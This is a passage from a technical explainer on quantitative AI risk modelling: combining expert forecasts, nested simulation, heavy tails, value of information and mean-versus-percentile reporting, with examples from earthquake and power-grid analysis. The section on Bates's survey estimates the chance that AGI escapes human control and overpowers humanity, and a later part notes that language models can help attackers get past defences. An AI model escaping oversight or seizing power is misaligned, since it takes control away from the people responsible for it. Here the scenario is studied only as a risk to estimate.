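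Each method is sensitive to a different expert. If the optimist said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, a difference few people can judge, the average probability would barely move, but the log-odds estimate would fall tenfold, to 0.03%. An answer of exactly zero would make the log-odds estimate zero, whatever the other expert believed. If the pessimist said 20% instead of 10%, the average probability would double, while the log-odds estimate would rise only by half. One very pessimistic expert on a small panel can therefore largely determine the average probability.

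Neither kind of average is right if the experts have independent evidence. Suppose two experts start from a probability of 1%, and each then makes a separate discovery that raises it to 10%. Each discovery multiplies the odds by 11, so together they raise the probability to 55%. Both kinds of average would leave it at 10%. AI specialists mostly read the same papers and test the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

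In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a group of concerned specialists put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a group of sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 10%, and averaging the log-odds gives 1.7%.

A long enough record could show which method works better. If 5% were the correct probability whenever two experts disagreed in this way, 60 such cases would have a 95% chance of including at least one disaster. If 0.33% were correct, the chance would be 18%. Nobody has 60 comparable cases with known outcomes, so an analyst who relies on a divided panel should calculate the expected loss both ways.

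## Carrying both uncertainties through to the loss

In the invented example of two events in five years, each causing at least $1 billion in damage, neither the event rate nor the tail index is known. Each combination of the two gives an expected annual loss, λ × μ. The overall expected annual loss is the average of these products, which may differ from the product of the average rate and the average severity.

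### The average of a product

Let λ₀ be the average of the possible rates and μ₀ the average of the possible mean severities. Suppose the true values differ from these averages by d and e. Then

λ × μ = (λ₀ + d)(μ₀ + e) = λ₀μ₀ + λ₀e + μ₀d + de.

Both d and e average zero, so the two middle terms disappear from the average:

expected annual loss = λ₀ × μ₀ + average of (d × e).

The last term is the *covariance* of the rate and mean severity. It is positive if high rates tend to go with high severities and negative if high rates tend to go with low severities. It is zero if the two are independent, so that learning one would not change the analyst's view of the other.

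The invented record gives a mean rate of 0.5 events a year with the Jeffreys prior. The three tail indices, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5, are equally likely. With losses capped at $1 trillion, they give mean severities of $24.1 billion, $6.0 billion and $2.9 billion, which average $11.0 billion. If rate and severity are independent, the expected annual loss is 0.5 × $11.0 billion = $5.5 billion.

Only the mean of the rate matters for the $5.5 billion figure, which would be the same if the analyst knew that the rate was exactly 0.5 instead of being 90% sure that it lies between 0.11 and 1.11. But the spread of the rate changes the percentiles of the expected annual loss. With a known rate, the expected annual loss is $1.5 billion, $3.0 billion or $12.1 billion, depending on the tail index. With an uncertain rate, it has a 5th percentile of $0.5 billion, a median of $2.8 billion and a 95th percentile of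 $19.6 billion. The chance of three or more events next year also rises, from 1.4% to 2.5%.

Using the average tail index, however, understates the expected loss. The average index, 1.1, gives a mean severity of $6.0 billion and an expected annual loss of only $3.0 billion. Lowering the index from 1.1 to 0.7 adds $18 billion to mean severity, while raising it to 1.5 subtracts only $3 billion, so the two errors do not cancel. An analyst can safely replace an uncertain input with its average only if the loss is proportional to that input and the input is independent of the others. Otherwise, the analyst has to calculate the loss for each possible value and then average the losses.

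### Simulation in two loops

The formula gives the average loss but not the chance of an especially bad year, or how uncertain that chance is. *Nested simulation* estimates both. The outer loop draws values for the unknown parameters, and the inner loop simulates chance events with those values held fixed. For the invented example, the steps are:

1. Draw a rate λ from its posterior distribution and a tail index α from the three possible values. If the two are linked, draw them as a pair.
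2. Simulate one year. Draw the number of events from a Poisson distribution with mean λ. For each event, draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and set the loss to U^(−1/α) billion dollars, or to $1 trillion if that is lower. Add up the losses.
3. Repeat step 2 for 10,000 years with the same λ and α. The average annual total estimates the expected annual loss for this pair, and the share of years above each total gives one exceedance curve.
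4. Return to step 1 and repeat the whole process 1,000 times, which produces 1,000 averages and 1,000 curves.
5. Average the 1,000 averages to get the overall expected annual loss. Use the spread of the curves to show the uncertainty about parameters.

The formula in step 2 gives a Pareto distribution, because U^(−1/α) exceeds x exactly when U is below x^(−α), which has probability x^(−α). If U is 0.01, the loss is $22 billion with an index of 1.5, $66 billion with 1.1 and $720 billion with 0.7.

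A single loop, which draws a new λ and α for every simulated year, takes less computation. It gives the same expected annual loss and the right overall probabilities for next year. But it mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so the analyst cannot see whether a 1% chance of disaster is well established or an average of very different probabilities.

A single loop can also give wrong results when it simulates several years. The chance of ten years without an event is 6.4% if one unknown rate applies throughout. If the program draws a new rate every year, the chance is only 1.0%, because high and low rates average out over the decade. The program therefore has to keep the same parameters for all the years, unless the analyst believes that they change.

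### A family of exceedance curves

*Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the general form of this calculation. It divides the unknown parameters into two groups. One group determines the probabilities of chance events, as λ and α do here. The other determines the outcomes of those events, as an uncertain damage function would. Fixing a value for every parameter gives one exceedance curve, and varying the values gives a family of curves.

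Their example is a sea dike that fails when waves lift the blocks off its face. The highest waves of the year and their steepness vary by chance. Eight other quantities are fixed but unknown, including the thickness of the blocks, the slope of the dike and the parameters of the wave distribution. The engineers had only a range for each of these eight.

Helton and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of the eight values and added the 256 combinations in which every value is at one end of its range. Random draws rarely come close to all eight limits at once, so the extra combinations help show how far apart the curves could be. But ranges alone give no basis for calling one curve more probable than another. To get percentiles or a mean, the analyst also has to assign probabilities within the ranges, and Helton and colleagues show how the results change when those probabilities are uniform.

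We can calculate the family directly for the invented example, because the frequency of events that cost more than x billion dollars is λ × x^(−α), up to the cap. The table shows how this frequency varies with the unknown rate λ and tail index α.

| Loss from one event | 5th percentile of frequency | Median frequency | Mean frequency | 95th percentile of frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion | Once in 170 years | Once in 31 years | Once in 19 years | Once in 6 years |
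| Over $100 billion | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 370 years | Once in 130 years | Once in 31 years |
| $1 trillion (the cap) | Once in 160,000 years | Once in 4,600 years | Once in 710 years | Once in 155 years |

The curves spread out as losses grow, with the 95th percentile about 28 times the 5th at $10 billion and about 1,000 times the 5th at the cap. The area under the curve of mean frequencies is the expected annual loss, $5.5 billion. The curve of median frequencies falls further below the mean curve as losses grow, because the few combinations with an index of 0.7 raise the mean much more than the median.

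In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) distinguishes six levels at which an analysis can treat uncertainty. The table applies them to the invented example.

| Level | Treatment | Result in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identify the hazard | AI events can cause at least $1 billion in damage |
| 1 | Worst case | One event costs $1 trillion |
| 2 | Plausible upper bounds | $27 billion a year, with a rate of 1.11 and an index of 0.7 |
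| 3 | Best estimates | $3.0 billion a year, with a rate of 0.5 and an index of 1.1 |
| 4 | A single risk curve | An event over $100 billion about once in 130 years |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | Such an event once in 31 to 5,000 years (90% range) |

A single loop reaches level 4, and nested simulation reaches level 5. The level 2 figure is well above the 95th percentile, $19.6 billion, because it combines a high rate with the lowest index, which are unlikely to both be right. Paté-Cornell does not recommend the highest level for every decision. If a safeguard is cheap and obviously useful, identifying the hazard may be enough.

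### When rate and severity rise together

The calculations so far treat rate and severity as independent, which may be wrong. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities. The rate is 0.2 with a tail index of 1.5, 0.5 with an index of 1.1, or 0.8 with an index of 0.7. The mean rate is still 0.5 and the average severity is still $11.0 billion, but the expected annual loss is

(0.2 × $2.9 billion + 0.5 × $6.0 billion + 0.8 × $24.1 billion) / 3 = $7.6 billion.

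The covariance adds $2.1 billion to the $5.5 billion. If the pairing is reversed, so that the highest rate goes with the thinnest tail, the covariance subtracts $2.1 billion instead and the expected annual loss is $3.4 billion. If the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that rate and severity rise together and a 50% chance that they are independent, the expected annual loss is about $6.6 billion.

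A more capable AI system could raise both frequency and severity. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that language models can increase the quantity and the quality of attacks. In its approach to misuse, frequency depends on how many attackers there are and how many attempts each makes. A better model could lead more people to attack and help each of them work faster. It could also help them get past the previously sufficient defences of targets such as power grids and banks, where a successful attack does more damage.

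Accidents may follow the same pattern. As a model improves, more firms use it and give it more important work, which creates more opportunities for something to go wrong. A fault in the model also affects more firms at once.

But capability could also push rate and severity in opposite directions. A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes per task, so its users may check it less and give it control over larger sums. Accidents would then become rarer but more severe. Frequent early accidents might also lead developers and governments to improve their defences, which would limit the damage from later ones. And defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses.

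*Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models* (Blier-Wong, 2026) reports that the link between frequency and severity is typically negative in ordinary insurance. For instance, a driver in a busy city may have many small collisions. This pattern is weak evidence about AI catastrophes, in which one cause may affect many firms at once.

The $1 billion threshold complicates the link further. Suppose every loss doubled, and the Pareto curve with an index of 1.1 also held for losses between $0.5 billion and $1 billion. Events that used to cost between $0.5 billion and $1 billion would now count, so the rate above $1 billion would rise by a factor of 2^1.1, or about 2.1. Apart from the effect of the cap, the distribution of losses above $1 billion would stay the same, so the increase in harm per event would appear in the record only as a higher event rate.

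### Evidence about the link

When an insurer has many policies, its data already reflect the link between rate and severity. Blier-Wong simulated a million policies with an average of half a claim a year and an average severity of 100. The average recorded claim overestimated mean severity by about 25%, because policies with larger claims also tended to have more of them.

The insurer needs this bias to estimate the expected loss, however, because the average number of claims multiplied by the average recorded claim gives the average total, including the covariance. An insurer that removed the bias from the severity and then multiplied it by the average number of claims would underestimate the total by about a fifth.

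The same method could work for a large collection of AI systems with different rates, but it cannot show whether a single unknown rate is linked to a single unknown tail index. The number of events is evidence about the rate, and their sizes are evidence about the index. If the two are independent in the prior, they remain independent in the posterior, however many events occur. Any link therefore has to come from the analyst's judgement about how the events happen.

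One way to include that judgement is to make every estimate for the same system. For one configuration of a system and its safeguards, *R-BED* (2026) defines the expected loss from AI failures as the chance of a failure, times the chance that a failure causes harm, times the average severity of that harm. An analyst could calculate this separately for a supervised chatbot and an autonomous agent, then average the results. Averaging each factor across the two systems first would lose the covariance between the factors. *R-BED* also points out that misuse or intended behaviour can cause harm without any technical failure, so a complete total has to include those cases separately.

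Another option is a *copula*, a function that links two or more distributions without changing any of them individually. Different copulas can give similar results in ordinary years but very different chances of several extremes at once. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) considers shocks that affect all of a software company's customers together, such as a drop in the quality of the AI model it uses or an attack that spreads through connected tools. There are too few AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly the extremes are linked, so the paper suggests using cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model updates as analogies.

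Touzet and colleagues note that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. Leaving them out amounts to assuming they are zero, which is also a judgement.

The link also affects how the expected loss changes after quiet years. Suppose five more years passed without an event. If the three rates and the three indices were independent, the expected annual loss would fall from $5.5 billion to $3.0 billion, because lower rates would become more likely. If high rates went with heavy tails, it would fall from $7.6 billion to $1.7 billion, because the quiet years would also be evidence against the heaviest tail. If high rates went with light tails, it would rise from $3.4 billion to $4.4 billion, because the quiet years would be evidence for the heaviest tail.

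### Simulation error when the tail is heavy

A simulation can give the wrong answer even if every assumption is correct. In the invented example, with rate and severity independent again, events that reach the $1 trillion cap contribute $1.4 billion to the expected annual loss of $5.5 billion, but they happen about once every 710 years on average. A single-loop simulation of 1,000 years has a 24% chance of containing no such events.

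The standard deviation of the annual loss is about $48 billion, almost nine times the mean. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 1% therefore takes about 750,000 simulated years. With a cap of $100 trillion, it takes about 23 million.

An analyst who needs only the mean does not have to simulate the events. The program can draw a rate and a tail index, multiply the rate by the capped mean severity, and average the results. About 14,000 draws give a standard error of 1%. In this example, the formula gives the exact answer, so no draws are needed.

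In nested simulation, running too few years in the inner loop exaggerates the uncertainty about parameters. The true standard deviation of the expected annual loss across parameter values is $6.5 billion. With only 100 simulated years for each pair of parameters, random variation in the inner loop raises the estimate to $8.1 billion. Simulating more years for each pair reduces this error.

Running more simulations cannot correct a severity distribution that leaves out the largest losses. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) studied the effect of cutting off the tail of an input in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*. They estimated the chance that the sum of many independent quantities exceeds a high level, and compared heavy-tailed quantities with light-tailed ones.

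When the tail is light, a very high sum usually comes from many values that are all somewhat above average, so removing the most extreme values has little effect on the estimated probability of such a sum. When the tail is heavy, a very high sum usually comes from one enormous value, and the estimated probability can fall almost to zero if the cut-off excludes that value.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues tried to estimate a probability of about 1 in 100,000 after excluding the highest 0.1% of values. For two heavy-tailed distributions, with tail indices of 2.5 and 4, the estimates missed nearly all of it. In another, they simulated directly from a sample of observations, which can never produce a value above the largest one observed. With 1,000 observations, the estimates were roughly right for light tails. For heavy tails, they were usually much too low even with 100,000 observations,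 and it took about a million to make them as accurate.

Bootstrapping did not reliably reveal the problem. For a distribution with a tail index of 4, the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time unless there were about 10 million observations. Fitting a generalized Pareto curve to the tail generally helped. But when Huang and colleagues fitted it to the highest 5% of the data, the share of intervals that contained the true value fell from about 90% with 10,000 observations to zero with a million, because the curve did not quite match the true distribution and more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

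Their proofs for heavy tails cover indices above 2 and apply to the probability of a high total, not to the average loss. The invented example has lower indices, but we can calculate directly how a cut-off affects its mean. The largest of the ten invented losses used earlier to estimate the tail index was $7 billion. If the true index is 1.1, losses above $7 billion account for two-thirds of the mean severity of $6.0 billion. An analyst who simulated future years by drawing from those ten losses would never draw a loss above $7 billion.

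Huang and colleagues recommend first checking whether the data have a heavy tail. If they do, the analyst should collect far more observations than the number of quantities in the sum divided by the probability of interest. In the invented example, about 1 event in 350 reaches the cap. For a single loss, the rule would therefore require far more than 350 events, which would take over 700 years at a rate of 0.5 a year. Where that much data is unavailable, Huang and colleagues advise decision makers to allow for a substantial underestimate.

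### Which input drives the result

The simplest check is to change one input at a time and hold the others fixed. The table shows how each choice changes the $5.5 billion estimate in the invented example.

| Input | Lower result from | Higher result from | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 0.11 a year | 1.11 a year | $1.2–12.2 billion |
| Tail index | 1.5 | 0.7 | $1.5–12.1 billion |
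| Loss cap | $100 billion | $100 trillion | $3.1–19.0 billion |
| Link between rate and severity | Opposite directions | Same direction | $3.4–7.6 billion |

These ranges are not all comparable. The range for the rate is a 90% interval, the range for the tail index covers every value the analyst considered, and the caps have no probabilities attached. A wider range of caps would make the cap look more important.

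An analyst can divide the variance of the expected annual loss among the inputs that have probabilities. If rate and severity are independent, uncertainty about the tail index alone accounts for about half of the variance and uncertainty about the rate for 28%. The remaining fifth comes from their interaction, since a high rate adds more to the expected loss when the tail is heavy. To estimate the tail index's share in a simulation, the analyst can group the runs by index, average the loss in each group, and divide the variance of those averages by the total variance.

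When a model has dozens of inputs, analysts often rank them by how strongly each correlates with the result. Simple correlations can mislead if the inputs are correlated with each other. In the version where the rate and the tail index move together, an input that hardly affected the loss would still look important if it rose and fell with the index.

Dividing an input into smaller parts can show more precisely where the uncertainty lies. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends this for the steps of an attack, partly because it shows where research would reduce uncertainty most. It also warns that a more detailed model can leave out routes that an expert would have considered when answering a broader question. Even a precise ranking of the modelled steps would then not show how important the omitted routes are.

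### What further data would be worth

An input is not worth studying if no plausible finding would change the decision, even if that input causes most of the uncertainty. Suppose a safeguard halves the event rate and costs $4 billion a year. If the expected loss without it is $5.5 billion a year, the safeguard prevents an average of $2.8 billion a year, so someone who cares only about average losses would not buy it.

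Suppose a study could reveal the true tail index before the decision. If the index is 0.7, the safeguard prevents $6.0 billion a year, which is $2.0 billion more than it costs. If the index is 1.1 or 1.5, the safeguard is still not worth its cost. There is a one-in-three chance of the first result, so the study is worth about $0.7 billion for each year the decision lasts. This is the *value of perfect information* about the tail index, and the most anyone should pay for the study.

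Perfect information about the rate would be worth only $0.3 billion a year. The safeguard would be worth buying only if the rate were above about 0.73. There is a 20% chance of that, and the average gain would be smaller. Learning both the rate and the severity would be worth about $0.9 billion.

Real studies are less reliable. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting an index of 0.7, and a 10% chance of wrongly reporting 0.7 when the index is 1.1 or 1.5. It would report 0.7 a third of the time and be right in 80% of those cases. Buying the safeguard after such a report gains $1.05 billion a year on average, so the study is worth $0.35 billion a year, half the value of perfect information.

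These values depend on the safeguard's price. At $7 billion a year, learning the tail index alone would be worth nothing, because even an index of 0.7 would not justify the purchase. At $1 billion, the safeguard is already worth buying. Learning the index would then be worth about $0.09 billion a year, only because it would let the buyer avoid the purchase if the index is 1.5.

Waiting for more events is a slow way to learn either quantity. Five more years with two more events would narrow the 90% interval for the rate from 0.11–1.11 to 0.17–0.85, if the rate stayed constant. Two more losses would add little information about the tail index.

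*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists other evidence that risk models need to combine, including data on how people use AI, incident reports, tests of model abilities, and *uplift studies*, which measure how much AI helps people cause harm. Most of this evidence bears more directly on how often harmful events happen than on how large they can become. In the invented example, with the safeguard at $4 billion a year, evidence about size is worth more than twice as much as evidence about frequency. Evidence about size could come from the losses in mid-sized events with several victims, or from studies of how damage grows as an outage lasts longer or an attack spreads to more firms.

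## Which figure to report: mean, median or a high percentile

In the invented example of two events in five years, each causing at least $1 billion in damage, the distribution of the expected annual loss has a median of $2.8 billion, a mean of $5.5 billion and a 95th percentile of $19.6 billion. An analyst who quotes only one of these figures can make the same calculation look reassuring or alarming.

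### How far apart the figures can be

The gap grows quickly with uncertainty. Suppose instead that the event rate has a median of 0.4 a year and mean severity has a median of $3 billion. Both are lognormal and independent, and each has a 90% range from a tenth of its median to ten times its median. In a lognormal distribution, that range extends 1.645 standard deviations of the logarithm in each direction, so

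σ = ln 10 / 1.645 = 1.40.

When two independent quantities are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add, which gives 2σ² = 3.92 for the product. The mean of a lognormal is its median times e to the power of half this variance:

mean / median = e^(3.92/2) ≈ 7.1.

The expected annual loss then has a median of $1.2 billion and a mean of $8.5 billion. The table shows the effect of narrower and wider ranges.

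| 90% range of each input, either side of its median | Mean ÷ median of the product | 95th percentile ÷ median | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 68th |
| Factor of 10 | 7.1 | 26 | 84th |
| Factor of 30 | 72 | 123 | 93rd |

When the factor is about 46, the mean reaches the 95th percentile. The median is $1.2 billion in every case, but the mean rises as analysts state more uncertainty.

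### The dispute in earthquake engineering

Earthquake engineers have argued for decades about which figure to use. They usually use a *logic tree*, in which the analyst lists alternative models or values at each branching point and gives each a weight. Every path through the tree produces one exceedance curve for the strength of shaking. At each level of shaking, the *mean hazard curve* is the weighted average of the frequencies from all the paths.

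McGuire, Cornell and Toro, in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005), argue that anyone who needs a single hazard curve should always use the mean. They point out that the mean fits modern interpretations of probability and existing practice in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. If the weights are the probabilities that each path is right, the weighted average follows from the ordinary rules of probability.

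The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* (1997) gives another argument for the mean. Percentile curves, including the median, depend on the analyst's partly arbitrary choice of which uncertainties to treat as chance variation and which as lack of knowledge, but the mean does not.

In the invented example, all events have so far shared one unknown tail index. Suppose instead that different kinds of AI system cause different events, so each event is equally likely to follow any of the three indices. The mean is still $5.5 billion. But the tail index now varies by chance from event to event and only the rate is unknown, so the median rises from $2.8 billion to $4.8 billion and the 95th percentile falls from $19.6 billion to $12.2 billion.

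Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer are among those who prefer percentiles, which show how confident the analyst is that the true frequency is lower. A few unlikely paths can dominate the mean. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, based on the 2023 US national earthquake model, include a warning about this and a map of the percentile at which the mean lies.

The mean also depends on how much doubt a team chooses to express. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) describes two large studies of nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States from around 1990. For a given site, the two median hazard curves were broadly similar, but one team had much wider ranges and so obtained a much higher mean. Cornell proposed correcting such cases by multiplying the median by a mean-to-median ratio from better-constrained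 studies, but AI has no such studies.

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, use coins to explain why the two sides disagree. Tim has two coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins before every toss, the long-run share of heads is 0.54. But if the same unknown coin is used for every toss, the long-run share is 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8. A logic tree resembles the second case, because the same unknown model of the earth applies every year. Marzocchi and his colleagues conclude that the mean is not the true hazard, and that testing a model against its mean alone can lead scientists to reject a reliable model.

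Defenders of the mean reply that using a percentile in its place breaks the rules of probability. Their argument is the stronger one when the goal is to estimate an expected loss. In both coin examples, a hundred tosses produce 54 heads on average, and 0.54 is the right probability for a bet on the next toss. The percentiles matter to someone who wants to know the long-run frequency itself or compare it with a record of past outcomes.

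In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008), Bommer and Scherbaum question whether the weights in real logic trees are proper probabilities, since that requires exactly one path through the tree to be right. They also suggest that it may make more sense to average the strength of shaking at a fixed return period than to average the frequencies.

Averaging before or after finding the loss for a given frequency can change the result a great deal. In the invented example, with a rate of 0.5 events a year, the loss that a single event exceeds once in 100 years is $14 billion, $35 billion or $267 billion, depending on the tail index. The average of these three losses is $105 billion. If we instead average the three frequencies of exceeding each loss, and then find the loss exceeded once in 100 years, the result is $73 billion.

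Designers of critical infrastructure use either the mean or the 84th percentile curve, according to Aldama-Bustos and Douglas. Some specialists want more than the mean where models are less mature, as they are for estimating how far the ground will slip along a fault. Models of AI losses are even less mature. For fault slip, Stephen Thompson proposes plotting percentile curves to show how undeveloped the models are, and considering higher percentiles for critical facilities. Abrahamson (2024) warns that the slip based on mean hazard at a fixed return period is, in many cases, unsuitable for designing such facilities.

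The National Academies panel also allowed an exception to its preference for the mean when new evidence may change the mean during a project's lifetime. The decision should then account for those possible changes. An increase could push the estimated hazard above a legal limit and force the owner to pay for expensive reinforcement, while a decrease would save little. Estimates of AI risk could change within months, so the exception probably applies to safeguards that would be expensive to add later.

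### A power grid with 324 paths

Todowede (2026), in *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis*, applies the earthquake method to Britain's power grid. The grid normally runs at 50 hertz. When a large power station or a cable from another country fails, the frequency drops. If it falls to 48.8 hertz, automatic switches start cutting off customers. About a million customers lost power this way in August 2019.

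The logic tree has six branching points, including which of two models predicts the drop and how well the emergency reserves work. With two or three options at each, there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 324 paths. The table shows how many times a year the frequency falls below each level.

| Frequency | Mean | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | 95th ÷ 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5 hertz | 2.26 | 2.68 | 0.52 | 9.8 | 19 |
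| 49.2 hertz | 0.213 | 0.168 | 0.023 | 1.22 | 53 |
| 48.8 hertz | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.238 | 238 |

The mean is slightly below the median for the mildest drops and more than twice the median for the deepest ones. At 48.8 hertz, the mean is one event in 50 years and the median is one in about 110. The paths with the highest rates, which together carry 5% of the weight, each give at least 0.238 events a year, so they contribute at least 0.05 × 0.238 = 0.012, more than half of the mean of 0.020.

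Todowede notes that the mean is the regulatory standard for earthquakes, but prefers the median for communicating with stakeholders because the median is more stable. The very high frequencies come mainly from a correction factor in the simpler of the two models, and that model has 40% of the weight. If the paths that produce these frequencies are plausible, they belong in the expected loss. If they aren't, giving them less weight is better than reporting the median, and would lower the mean as well.

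We cannot settle the question from the record, which contains one drop to 48.8 hertz in about 12 years. The chance of at least one such drop in that time is 21% if the true frequency equals the mean and 10% if it equals the median. The grid has also changed over those years.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The same choice of summary explains a strikingly low estimate of AI risk. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay for a forecasting competition, Bates estimates the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), once invented, escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. Bates follows a chain of six steps proposed by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, including whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones and whether a misbehaving system could gain enough power to overcome humanity.

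Bates, a health economist, surveyed 42 people from communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Bates made each of 5,000 synthetic forecasts by picking one respondent's answer for each step at random and multiplying the six answers. The risk was below 3% in about half of the forecasts and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging the log-odds.

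The low figures arise because one low answer makes the whole product low, even if the other answers are high. Suppose there are only two steps, and half the respondents answer 10% to each and the other half 90%. Picking an answer to each step independently at random gives four equally likely combinations, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of these are below 10%, but the arithmetic mean of all four is 25%, the same as the product of the average answers, 50% × 50%. Mixing answers independently in this way spreads the risk out without lowering its arithmetic mean.

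Critics therefore objected to the 1.6%, arguing that a bet should be based on the arithmetic mean of Bates's simulated worlds, which was about 10%. Suppose the chance of some event is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and a bet pays $80 if it happens and loses $20 if it does not. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. Someone who averaged the log-odds would get 9% and turn down a profitable bet.

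Bates replied that averaging log-odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts, but expressed only a weak preference for it. Bates thought it more important that no single figure can replace the full distribution. The essay illustrates the problem with relying on the mean by noting that the average person has slightly fewer than two legs, a figure that matches no actual person.

The critics are right about expected losses. If a catastrophe would cause the same loss in every simulated world, the expected loss is that loss times the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Averaging log-odds may make sense for experts' noisy estimates based on the same evidence, but *'Dissolving' AI Risk* treats the 5,000 results as worlds we might live in.

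The method also assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated, which Bates acknowledges is a serious weakness. In the two-step example, if the people who answered 10% to one question also answered 10% to the other, the combined probability would be either 1% or 81%, with a mean of 41% instead of 25%. Correlated answers may help explain why Bates's respondents gave a higher average of 23.2% when asked directly about the overall risk.

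The spread is still useful for deciding what to study. In Bates's simulation, whether people could contain a misbehaving system was among the answers that best separated the safest worlds from the most dangerous. Evidence on that step could change policy more than a better estimate of the average risk. Bates also suggests preparing separate strategies for a low-risk and a high-risk world. Half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, but the spread measures disagreement among 42 survey respondents, so this does not establish a 50% chance that the risk is low. The share below 3% fell to between 35% and 40% when the simulation used only the self-described experts, or adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers.

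### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Insurers and banks also use two summaries of the loss in a single year. The 99% *value at risk* is the loss that a year has a 1% chance of exceeding. The 99% *expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

In the invented example, with a loss cap of $1 trillion per event, the 99% value at risk is about $76 billion and the expected shortfall is about $350 billion. If the cap rises to $100 trillion, the value at risk does not change, because it does not depend on how large the losses are in the worst 1% of years. The expected shortfall rises to about $1.7 trillion. An insurer that held $76 billion would fail in one year in 100 under either cap, but its unpaid claims in such a year would average about $270 billion with the lower cap and $1.6 trillion with the higher one.

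These figures depend on three assumed tail indices and an assumed cap, so they are less precise than they look. *R-BED* recommends reporting tail measures only where there is a defensible loss distribution, and otherwise using stress scenarios without a tail figure. A payment company with thousands of recorded AI errors and a firm limit on each transaction might have such a distribution for its ordinary losses, but nobody has one for AI catastrophes.

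An insurer can still cap its own expected shortfall, whatever the tail index, by setting limits on its policies.

### Choosing a figure for a decision

The table matches common decisions to figures from the invented example, with the cap at $1 trillion.

| Decision | Figure to use | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a safeguard's cost with the losses it prevents | Mean expected annual loss | $5.5 billion |
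| Set capital for an insurer covering all the damage | 99% expected shortfall | About $350 billion |
| Be 95% confident that the average annual loss is below a limit | 95th percentile of expected annual loss | $19.6 billion |
| Be 95% confident that next year's loss is below a limit | 95% value at risk | About $12 billion |
| Decide whether to pay for more research | Range of expected annual loss | $0.5–19.6 billion (90% range) |

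A rule such as "95% confident that the loss is below X" therefore has to specify whether the loss is next year's or the annual average over many years. Next year's loss has a 95% chance of being below $12 billion, partly because there is a 63% chance of no event, which also makes the median loss zero. A single year without an event has little effect on the average over many years, and the 95th percentile of that average is higher because the tail index may be 0.7.

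Using the wrong figure can reverse a decision. Suppose a safeguard halves the event rate and costs $2 billion a year. It is worth buying if judged by the mean, which falls by $2.8 billion a year in expected losses, but not if judged by the median, which falls by only $1.4 billion. Judged by the 95th percentile, it would seem worth buying at any price up to $9.8 billion a year, more than three times what it saves on average. A government may be willing to pay more than the average saving to avoid a disaster it could not recover from, but it should then state how much extra weight it gives to such disasters. Using the 95th percentile hides that choice and makes the extra weight depend on how uncertain the analyst is.

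## What published calculations for AI harms have done

Few researchers have carried a calculation for AI harms all the way to an expected annual loss. One of the most detailed attempts comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They range from phishing by amateurs to ransomware against small and large firms, sabotage of power utilities, and espionage by a leading state. Each model has the same form:

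expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The first three factors multiply to the event rate, and the last is the mean severity.

### The ransomware model without AI

The most fully documented model covers criminal groups of about ten people that attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal the firm's data, and then encrypt it. In the baseline, AI gives attackers no significant help.

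| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |

Murray and colleagues estimated the number of groups by starting from about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from its developers. They assumed that 200 of these are groups of the right size, that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This gives 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29, or about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. For the ransom figure, they assumed that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000.

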